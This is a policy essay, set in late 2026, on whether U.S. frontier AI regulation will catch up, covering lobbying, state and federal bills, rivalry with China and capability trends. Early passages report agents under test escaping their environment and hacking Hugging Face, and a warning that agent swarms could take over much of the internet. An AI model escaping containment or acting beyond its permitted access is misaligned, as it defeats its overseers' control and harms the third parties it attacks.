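Before a disaster, lobbying is one-sided because companies know roughly what a new rule would cost them, while the future victims don't know who they are. After a focusing event (a sudden, visible harm that puts a neglected problem on the political agenda), there are identifiable victims and a company to blame. Politicians then gain by acting, and they can vote for bills that had stalled. Several older industries acquired their regulators this way. Tegmark's example is thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. He wants AI companies, like drug companies, to have to show that a product is safe before releasing it, and he expects them to put far more effort into safety once sales depend on it.

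The incidents of summer 2026 fit this pattern only in part. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tegmark called it a canary in the coal mine but conceded that it had done no enormous harm. The sponsors of what they describe as the three strongest state laws on frontier AI used a similar phrase, "warning shot", in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). An incident that injures nobody is much easier to forget than thalidomide.

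A demonstration of what a model can do may have some of the effect of a disaster on people who follow the field closely. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used to support only transparency laws. He argues that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He changed his position after his company built Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that the risks "are clearly here" and called for binding regulation modelled on the FAA. The general public may need more than a model's test results to be persuaded.

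Tegmark also argues that fear of losing to China won't outweigh fear of an accident, because the Chinese government likes to be in control and would never let a company build something that might overthrow it. He says China has already restricted its AI companies more than America has restricted its own, and that Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev reached agreements on nuclear weapons with very little trust between them. This argument works well for systems that might escape everyone's control, but it is weaker for a model that is merely very good at hacking, because either government might want to have it first.

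### Changing intuitions about software

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, proposed a psychological explanation in July 2026 on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet. The usual arguments against regulating AI, such as government incompetence or the benefits of technology, apply to most other industries, so they can't explain why AI is treated differently. She speculates that the real reason is that AI runs on computers, and people feel that information should be free and can't do anything by itself. Regulating how numbers move inside a machine seems to them like regulating mathematics. She asks readers to imagine companies breeding new biological creatures already as capable as humans at many tasks. Governments would be very unlikely to leave that industry alone.

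Grace thinks the intuition is wrong because computation already moves things in the physical world. Grace also thinks the intuition may soon fade as more important events begin on computers. This could happen without a disaster, because people might get used to software that drives cars and runs businesses, and come to see it as something governments ought to control.

One of her readers replied that governments do regulate what happens on computers, since banking, one of the most regulated parts of the economy, is now largely online. He thinks AI is lightly regulated because it is new. Many industries that are now tightly controlled had far fewer rules in the eighteenth century, and social media is only now getting real regulation, after about 20 years.

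The banking example doesn't show that legislators will write strict rules for something that began as software, because governments regulated banks long before banks had computers, and the rules stayed in force when the ledgers went online. AI's newness can't fully explain its lighter regulation either, because a drug invented this year still faces the full approval process. How strictly a new product is regulated depends on whether it falls into a category that the law already covers.

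The two explanations also imply different timetables. If Grace is right, the law could change within a few years as AI becomes more active in the world. Chatbots reached a mass public in late 2022, so if serious regulation takes as long as it did for social media, it would arrive in the early 2040s. A further difficulty for Grace's prediction is that when software causes a physical accident, legislators may regulate the physical object. A driverless car that hits someone could lead to stricter rules for cars but no new rules for the developers of frontier models.

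### Conflicting state laws

The third mechanism doesn't depend on a change in public opinion. A developer usually offers the same model across the country, so every new state law adds to its costs everywhere. Once enough states have passed laws, a company that had opposed all regulation may prefer a single federal law, and Congress can then legislate with the industry's support. In their summary of the FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill on frontier AI, the sponsors promised uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports.

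The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions, and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

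Most of these bills concern other uses of AI, so the patchwork facing frontier developers is smaller than it looks from these numbers. The laws of California, New York and Illinois are much alike, and where their reporting deadlines differ, a developer can satisfy them all by meeting the shortest. Laws truly conflict only when obeying one means breaking another. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gives the example of laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. That is a real problem, but it concerns online safety rather than frontier models.

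OpenAI calls its more cooperative version of the idea reverse federalism. States pass similar laws that together amount to a national baseline, and Congress eventually writes that baseline into federal law. But the more closely the state laws agree, the less a company gains from a federal statute, so the industry has less reason to demand one.

A single national rule might also be weaker than the state laws it replaced. The first major attempt at federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that offered nothing in exchange. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1 in July 2025. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed in June 2026 to override state laws for three years as part of a federal framework, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).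 Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would have barred states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline with floor preemption, under which stricter state laws survive. This protects the public against a weak federal law, but companies could still face different rules in different states, so they have much less reason to support it than a uniform law.

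### Companies that want common rules

An accident at one AI company can hurt the others, because customers and officials may blame the whole industry. Suppose an accident at either of two developers would cost each of them $100 million. Precautions cost a developer $20 million and cut the chance of an accident at its own site from 20 percent to 5 percent. A developer that acts alone reduces its own expected losses by $15 million, which is less than it spends. If both take precautions, each spends $20 million and reduces its expected losses by $30 million. Neither will act first, but both would be better off if a law required both to take precautions.

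Amodei (2026) made a version of this argument after the Hugging Face attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dated 12 September 2026, he wrote that every frontier developer should behave as if the incident had happened to it. He warned that AI was speeding up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over much of the internet. He called for slower progress in three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which he compared to having supervisors inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because some of this coordination is legally difficult. The last step was coordination with authoritarian governments, including China's.

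Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was also supportive. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Governments were less receptive. Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress couldn't rush legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times saw the plan as an attempt to hold back China.

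OpenAI had asked for legislation three days before Amodei's essay. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, said the company wanted mandatory national rules based on what models can do, including common tests, independent assessments and incident reports. He also gave a commercial reason, arguing that technical leadership will be worth little if people and institutions don't trust AI enough to adopt it. A hospital has no good way to test a frontier model for itself, so a credible outside check could make it more willing to buy. Lehane urged Congress to act before it adjourned, but by early December it had not passed such a law.

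In July more than 1,100 scientists and senior staff, including employees of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, called on the American government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" AI development. Their letter is useful evidence because its signatories might lose money if development slowed. But they asked for the option to slow down, which a government could create without requiring anyone to get a model approved.

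### Whether companies want to be bound

Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry, objects to Amodei's plan in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) because regulation can protect a company as well as restrain it. He observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. He agrees that competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the companies should police themselves.

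OpenAI's record gives more grounds for suspicion. It lobbied against California's SB 53 in 2025, and a year later asked the state to strengthen it by requiring companies to monitor models during training and testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, as saying that such requirements could create a "moat" around established developers. OpenAI itself warned in 2025 that young firms often can't absorb compliance costs that large firms can. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* adds that well-resourced developers already do everything OpenAI wants Congress to require. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has also personally funded a political group that campaigns against state AI rules.

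The argument that large AI companies want regulation to keep out competitors has limits. Lehane wants the federal duties to apply only to a handful of rich laboratories, and the heaviest state duties already fall only on large developers, though some start-ups say such exemptions don't spare them. A rule can also be useful even if companies support it for selfish reasons. Requiring drug trials favours large companies, but it also keeps ineffective drugs off the market. Kimura himself thinks OpenAI's proposals might both protect the company and be necessary.

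It is more revealing to look at the terms that would cost a company something. One is a government power to block a release. By July, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outside testing before release, but they disagreed about who should decide:

- Amodei wanted a federal agency like the FAA that could block a model from its first day.
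- Hassabis preferred a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokers fund and federal officials oversee. Its reviews would start as voluntary and might later become a condition of sale.
- Altman proposed an American-led forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would certify countries and companies and use access to models and markets to make them comply.

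OpenAI's domestic plan is also weaker than it sounds. It would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, to evaluate a model before its release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the centre could not block the model, and that the developer could release it if the evaluation missed a deadline. An understaffed centre would therefore have little effect on releases. Under the same rules, a company could sell a drug whenever the FDA missed its review deadline.

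Anthropic has accepted more of the terms that would burden it. Its June framework says that developers that obey federal rules should not be immune under state law (Anthropic, 2026). In November Amodei added that federal law should mainly set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. He also proposed legal limits on AI systems that improve themselves in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). These positions are hard to explain as an attempt to escape state law. Yet they are only proposals, and Anthropic's voluntary promise shows how a commitment can shrink. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have let evaluators in without giving them the full access of employees, partly to protect trade secrets.

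The developers agree most on tests and reports and least on who may block a release. Pressure from companies is therefore more likely to produce audits and reporting duties than a requirement for approval before release, unless something else leads Congress to go further.

### Gradual law, overreaction and executive control

The gap could close through ordinary legislation. States would pass more laws, Congress would turn the common parts into a federal statute, and later amendments would add powers as officials learned how to use them. The nearest example, the FRONTIER Act, would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess developers. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". But it relies on audits and reports rather than the kind of approval the FDA requires for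 medicines. Third Way, a centrist policy group, would go much further and require a review before every frontier release.

Nat Purser, who works on policy at an institute that favours compulsory audits, expects "real dealmaking potential" in the Congress that meets in January 2027, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for both parties but warns that divided government makes the timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Trahan may have to proceed without her Republican partner, Obernolte. He had not accepted her changes to their bill by the end of November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

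Other observers expect a sudden change. Phil Aroneanu, whose group Irreplaceable campaigns for a halt to frontier development, told the Associated Press that the position of those who want to "let it rip" would "break dramatically", which he would welcome. *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026), by Anton Leicht and Alasdair Phillips-Robins of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns that a government surprised by a dangerous model may find that a crackdown is its only option. After Mythos appeared, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested that developers should prove a model safe before release, as drug companies do with medicines.

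A law passed in such a mood might ban open models, whose weights anyone can download, or require a licence for every frontier release. But Leicht and Phillips-Robins say neither the government nor private evaluators are ready to test models at scale. A licensing office that opened next month would have to either delay every model or approve models without much evidence. The licence requirement would formally close the gap, but officials would know hardly more about the models than before.

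The third route is direct control by the president and the security agencies, without a new statute. The suspension of Fable 5 and the government's restriction of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 have already shown how this can happen. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect the military or the intelligence agencies to take over if civilian agencies can't cope with the next threat. Evaluations might then be secret, and a company's relations with the White House could matter as much as its safety. A developer that discovered its model could help make biological weapons might also keep quiet, since no law would require it to tell the government and it could lose the product if it did.

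The executive branch can impose controls much faster than Congress can, but they can end just as quickly. Both sets of restrictions ended within weeks. Such controls may still make the gradual route more likely, because companies that have lost a product to an unexplained order have a reason to want published rules and a right of appeal.

### What would count against this view

The claim that the gap will close needs a deadline, or its supporters can always answer that AI is still new. For the version that expects incidents and elections to lead to regulation, a fair deadline is January 2029, when the next Congress ends. If an AI system caused deaths or very large losses before then and Congress still passed nothing binding, the comparison with thalidomide would look weak.

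Some evidence suggests the gap won't close. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department sued. In Utah, Fiefia's frontier AI bill passed a House committee without opposition, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He later beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, so the bill's failure doesn't show that voters opposed it. The EU, which has the strongest Western law, has agreed to weaken it, The Next Web reports.

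A federal statute would also count against this view if it replaced the state laws with lighter duties, because the gap would then widen. Anthropic has asked for a power to block unsafe models, and OpenAI for mandatory tests. If either company lobbied against a bill that contained what it had publicly requested, its call for regulation would be much weaker evidence that the gap will close.

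## The case that the gap will last

People who want aviation-style rules for frontier AI can still expect governments not to adopt them. Most of the reasons are political and would hold even if everyone agreed that the risks were serious. The costs of strict rules would fall on a few rich companies, which would have strong reason to fight them. Governments also fear falling behind each other, AI improves faster than legislatures work, and in the United States it is much easier to block a law than to pass one.

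### Organised interests

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group often defeats a large one in politics. Suppose a safety rule would cost six developers $100 million a year each and spare the public $3 billion a year in expected harm. The rule is worth having because it saves five times what it costs, but the saving is only $10 a year for each of 300 million people. A developer could sensibly spend tens of millions of dollars to defeat the rule, while few people would give up an afternoon for $10. Each person would also get the same benefit if others did the campaigning. The six developers have less of this problem because each knows that its contribution matters and can see whether the others are contributing.

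Companies outnumber everyone else in the lobbying on AI. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI at least once in 2025, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 percent in 2022. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the pairings of a lobbyist with a client, and unions, universities and advocacy groups for the rest. But these figures are weak evidence about frontier developers in particular. They include lobbying on data centres and self-driving cars, and a lobbyist who mentioned AI once counts as much as one who worked on nothing else. Most of the activity was for clients outside the technology sector, such as hospitals, retailers and arms makers.

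Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, 2026) and more than $53 million in the first quarter of 2026 (Oprysko, *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, 2026). The frontier developers' own budgets are smaller but growing quickly. In the first half of 2026 OpenAI spent $2.22 million, nearly twice as much as a year earlier, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly three times as much (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, 2026, citing a Financial Times report). Between July and September OpenAI spent $1.53 million and Anthropic $2.11 million, a record quarter for both (Infobae, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*, 2026). Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter (UA.News, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent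 record sums on lobbying in the US*, 2026).

These sums are tiny for such companies. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion, so its lobbying that quarter cost about a dollar for every million dollars of that valuation. Olson's argument doesn't require large sums, since influence costs little when few people on the other side are paying attention. But the totals don't measure how hard the industry is fighting regulation, since Anthropic, which has asked for binding rules, spends more on lobbying than OpenAI does.

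Campaign money is easier to interpret because the main donors declared their aims. Two networks of super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections, focused on AI in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants light federal rules. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic and Dario Amodei, wants stricter ones. The table uses post-election figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which listed two of Leading the Future's races as undecided.

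| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| How many of them won | 41 | 10 |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future won 85 percent of its races, but mostly in safe seats, where its candidates would probably have won anyway. A few days before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's network did try to rescue the Republican senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, but she lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) put the spending on her behalf at $4.8 million in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

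A super PAC can also influence politicians by frightening them. Sledge traces the method to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024, partly to punish candidates who favoured regulation. If it works, other politicians keep quiet and the group doesn't have to spend money on them. Leading the Future's main target was Bores, the architect of New York's RAISE Act, who lost a Democratic congressional primary in June.

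The race is weak evidence that money wins elections, because Bores's supporters spent much more than his opponents. Fortune (2026) put the totals at $19 million for him and $8 million against, counting other pro-safety groups as well as Public First. The winner, Micah Lasher, received large sums from neither side and promised not to take his cues from either company. The victory also hurt Leading the Future. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, NDTV Profit reports. Byron Donalds came out in favour of state AI rules, although the group had supported his campaign for governor of Florida with more than $2 million in advertising.

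Other technology donors gave far more than either network. Elon Musk alone gave more than $445 million, including $205 million to support a Senate candidate in Texas who lost, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. These results make it harder to argue that the industry can buy the Congress it wants, but they don't prove that voters rejected candidates because of AI money. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran.

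Olson's argument also assumes that only one side is organised. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, complained that all the money was going to opponents of regulation, Infobae reports. Musk's donations partly support his complaint, but of the two networks devoted to AI, the one that wanted stricter rules spent more. It didn't have to collect $10 from everyone who would benefit, because it had a few very rich donors. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that $20 million came from Anthropic. According to Sledge, the company gave the money to an affiliated nonprofit on condition that none of it went to elections. But with so few funders, the movement for stricter rules could lose much of its money if Anthropic's interests changed.

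More organised opponents may emerge as AI threatens established jobs. Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* argues that groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers could press a general regulator of AI models to protect them, and that the regulator could gradually extend its reach to please them. The essay presents this as a warning against creating such a regulator, but the argument also undermines the idea that concentrated interests always favour light rules. However, a teachers' union would mainly want limits on AI in schools, and might care little whether anyone had tested a model for its ability to help make a biological weapon.

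### Rivalry between governments

A government that regulates its own developers slows them down, while other countries get some of the safety benefit without slowing theirs. If officials think the leading country in AI will gain a lasting military or economic advantage, they may prefer the risk of an accident to the risk of coming second. Officials elsewhere can reason the same way, so every country may end up with lighter rules than it would choose if it had no rivals. This could happen without lobbying, and even if officials take the dangers seriously.

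Trump treats beating China as a priority of AI policy. On 26 September 2026 he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News and the Associated Press). Companies and their allies use the same argument. Leading the Future, a pro-AI super PAC, says in its mission statement that it opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority" (quoted in Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). One of its first advertisements did not mention AI directly, but promoted a Texas candidate's support for American technology in the race to beat China (Gold, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, 2025).

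How far a rule would set a country back in such a race depends on the rule's form. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead of Chinese ones, and a new law adds a three-month review before each release. If a company can keep training its next model while officials review the last one, every release comes three months later. The lead falls to six months and stays there, because the delays don't add up from one model to the next. A limit on the pace of training would set American developers back further, because they would lose ground every year that their rivals did not accept a similar limit. Competition with China is therefore a much stronger argument against a slowdown than against a test before release. Chinese companies already have to wait for officials to clear their public chatbots, although those officials mostly check content.

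The Cold War suggests that rivals can regulate dangerous technologies and even agree on limits. The United States created the FAA in 1958 and licensed civilian reactors while competing with the Soviet Union in aviation and nuclear power. The two governments limited their missile launchers in 1972, and in 1987 agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and admit each other's inspectors. But rivalry did shield military programmes from ordinary regulation. American nuclear weapons plants did not need the licences that commercial reactors did. A frontier model is harder to classify as civilian or military because a company can sell the same model to hospitals and to the armed forces.

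Arms control worked best when each side could check what the other was doing. Each could count the other's missile silos by satellite, so cheating was risky. The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons programme after joining. AI falls between these cases. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but they can't show whether the computers inside are training a forbidden model or running an ordinary one. Anyone who obtains the finished model's weights can also copy them.

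The United States and China have at least started to talk. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump made his remark about brakes the next day. An incident channel could keep an accident from turning into a confrontation, but it doesn't limit what either country may build. The first strategic arms talks took about two and a half years to produce an agreement, so it is too early to call this dialogue a failure or a precedent.

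A president can act on the argument that America must beat China even if voters don't find it persuasive. American voters may care less about the race than politicians assume. Miller and colleagues quote Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology companies, who said after the midterms that "'beat China' did not resonate at all" where her party needed it to.

Fear of a foreign rival can also lead officials to control a particular model tightly while leaving the general law as light as before. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports that competition from China and rapid technical progress have pushed the administration into decisions about model releases, mostly one company at a time. Gregory Allen, a technology policy analyst, regards the lack of rules that apply to everyone as a real gap in policy, and the suspension of Claude Fable 5 fits his description.

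### The speed of AI

Even a legislature that wanted to regulate AI might act too late. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on each task, and then estimates how long a task a model can finish half the time. If that length doubles every four months, it doubles six times in two years:

24 months ÷ 4 months = 6 doublings, and 2^6 = 64.

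If a law took effect 24 months after the bill was introduced, it would therefore apply to AI systems that could do tasks 64 times as long as systems could when it was drafted. METR estimated in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. Sixty-four times that is at least 1,024 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. A 24-month delay is realistic, since New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and the act takes effect in January 2027, more than 18 months later, not counting drafting.

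The four-month figure comes from recent estimates. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) used "roughly every four months", and the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) found 4.2 months using a stricter standard, the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put it at 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. Over two years, the shorter figure gives an increase of nearly 300 times and the longer one about 13 times.

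METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the recent part of the trend is uncertain, and the next two years are a projection. Most of the tasks are in software and related technical work, where success is fairly easy to check. A model that can finish a task 64 times as long also isn't necessarily 64 times as dangerous. Still, even at the slowest of these rates, legislators would be regulating systems much more capable than the ones they had studied.

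The delay can recur when the law needs changing. Dickinson (2026), who opposes special laws for new technologies, describes regulators in *Law Proofing the Future* as having to guess where a technology is going and "codifying answers before the questions have even stabilized". Amending an agency's rule is so slow and legally risky that officials often issue informal guidance instead. An AI law could therefore remain in force for years after its tests had stopped measuring anything important. The law would formally have closed the gap, but officials would be little better able to stop a dangerous model.

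This problem is worst for rules that describe the technology in detail. A list of required hacking tests might be obsolete before it took effect, and a threshold of 10^26 operations will miss dangerous models if developers learn to train them with less computing power. Legislators can avoid much of this by writing rules about firms or outcomes:

- A rule about firms gives officials continuing access to a company, whatever it is building. Bank examiners don't need a new statute each time a bank invents a new kind of loan.
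- A rule about outcomes names the harm to prevent. California's definition of catastrophic risk counts deaths, injuries and dollars, which will mean the same thing in 2030 as they do now.

Congress did something similar in 1962, when it required well-controlled trials for drugs in general. The requirement has since covered classes of medicines that nobody could make at the time. Legislators can also let an agency change the technical details. The EU AI Act, for example, allows the Commission to revise the compute threshold without a new law.

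These methods move the problem from the legislature to the regulator. Examiners with standing access still have to understand what they see, and an official who must prevent 50 deaths has to judge in advance whether a model could cause them. The speed of AI progress is therefore a better argument against detailed statutes than against regulation in general. It could make regulation come sooner, because faster progress leaves less time between the first warnings and an incident that voters notice.

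### Blocking power

A federal AI law has to pass the House and the Senate, where it needs 60 votes, and survive a possible presidential veto. Its opponents need to block it at only one of these stages. NDTV Profit points out that this makes access to a few lawmakers valuable even to a group that could never pass a bill of its own. Opponents who can't stop a bill may still get its sponsors to weaken it.

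The states are harder to block because there are 50 of them. In 2025 the industry and its allies in Washington therefore tried to block them all at once through federal preemption, which Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026) describes as a dominant subject of that year's AI lobbying. Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their tax and spending bill, which could pass the Senate with a simple majority under the special rules for budget legislation. On 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

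Trump then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). An executive order can direct federal lawyers and, within limits, federal grants, but it cannot repeal a state law.

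The administration next targeted HB 286, Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill would have required large developers to publish a safety plan, report incidents within 15 days and, if children were likely to use their chatbots, publish a plan to protect them. It would also have let whistleblowers sue. It would not have let Utah stop a release, so the White House was opposing even a disclosure rule. The letter had no legal force, but the bill died in the Senate, Broadband Breakfast reports.

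On 20 March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The proposal treats state AI laws such as Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" wherever they clash with federal regulation, Broadband Breakfast reports. Under the established doctrine of implied preemption, a state law gives way if it conflicts with federal law, even if Congress never expressly overrode it. The doctrine is hard to apply here because Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI, so the argument must rest on older, more general laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, told the FTC that it has no authority to preempt state law. A court would have to decide the question.

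By early December 2026 none of these moves had produced a statute overriding a state law. The campaign has had more success before the issue reaches a judge. A state legislator who faces a federal lawsuit, a loss of broadband money or a hostile letter from a president of their own party may decide that a bill isn't worth the trouble. Colorado weakened its law before any court had ruled on the suits against it.

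Other states have ignored the pressure. The trade group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast. New York and Illinois are going ahead with their frontier AI laws. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a proposed three-year freeze. Amba Kak, a former FTC adviser who now helps run the AI Now Institute, told the Financial Times that the industry had resoundingly lost the fight in Congress over state laws, but that the companies had still had a good quarter because very little else had changed in regulation, as Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports.

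Her two observations are compatible, because the obstacles to passing a bill in Congress protect existing law. A minority of senators can block both a bill to create an FAA for AI and a bill to override the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. If each side keeps blocking the other, developers will continue to publish plans and report incidents under state law, and no American official will have statutory power to refuse approval to a model.

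## The case that lighter oversight is right for AI

Some people look at the regulatory gap and see nothing to correct. They don't claim that AI is harmless. They argue that the law should control what people do with AI rather than who may build it, that rules written too early do damage of their own, and that courts can make developers pay for harm. The best-known defenders of lighter rules would accept very different amounts of oversight:

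- Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, wants the least. His principle is "permissionless innovation", which R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* sums up. Unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, people should be free to experiment, and targeted laws should deal with specific abuses.
- Steven Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary at the Department of Energy, thinks governments can regulate how people use AI but can't control its development worldwide. In *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), he nevertheless wants officials to see developers' safety records.
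- Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, favours active oversight of AI's effects rather than of the technology. He made the case in Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI*, which he wrote before ChatGPT existed.
- Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, oppose licences for models but support transparency rules, audits and liability. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, treats AI as a powerful tool that will spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did.

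### Rules on uses

Use-based regulation controls what people do with a technology, such as diagnosis or lending, rather than how companies build it. Electricity is the usual analogy. The danger of a current depends on what it is connected to, so a building inspector checks the wiring in a house and the FDA reviews a defibrillator, but nobody licenses electricity itself for general release.

Much AI already comes under rules of this kind. A company that sells software to find tumours in scans generally needs the FDA's permission, an autopilot must meet the FAA's standards, and examiners can question the model a bank uses to approve loans. Narayanan and Kapoor say people who call AI a "wild west" are looking only at rules on models. They point out that aviation regulators held AI to existing safety standards instead of relaxing them to encourage its adoption.

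Developers also often can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one. Someone who asks a model for a persuasive email might want it for a marketing campaign or for a fraud, and the request may not show which. Blocking all such requests would deprive honest customers of a useful tool, while a criminal could get around a narrower block by rewording the request. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rely on email filters and safer browsers, which can catch a fraud whether a person or a model wrote the message. For biological weapons, they would similarly control the materials and equipment that an attacker needs.

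Yet use-based rules have a gap even in medicine. The FDA's authority over software depends largely on what the maker intends it to do. The agency regulates software that detects tumours, but usually not a general chatbot that its developer doesn't offer for diagnosis, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

Wheeler supports his position with railway history. He writes that governments regulated the effects of using tracks and switches, such as rates and the safety of workers, rather than the equipment itself. The distinction is less clear than he suggests, because regulating an effect often meant regulating the equipment that caused it. Congress ordered American railways in 1893 to fit better brakes and automatic couplers to protect workers, and federal safety standards have covered track, including switches, since 1971. Wheeler also expected AI to be so widespread that its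 oversight would have to involve every level of government, so his approach would not necessarily mean less regulation.

Koonin objects that developers could escape rules on AI development. Banks accept supervision because they need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. Koonin argues that an AI developer that found its supervisors intolerable could move abroad or publish its model. He adds that people can now do AI research in a bedroom.

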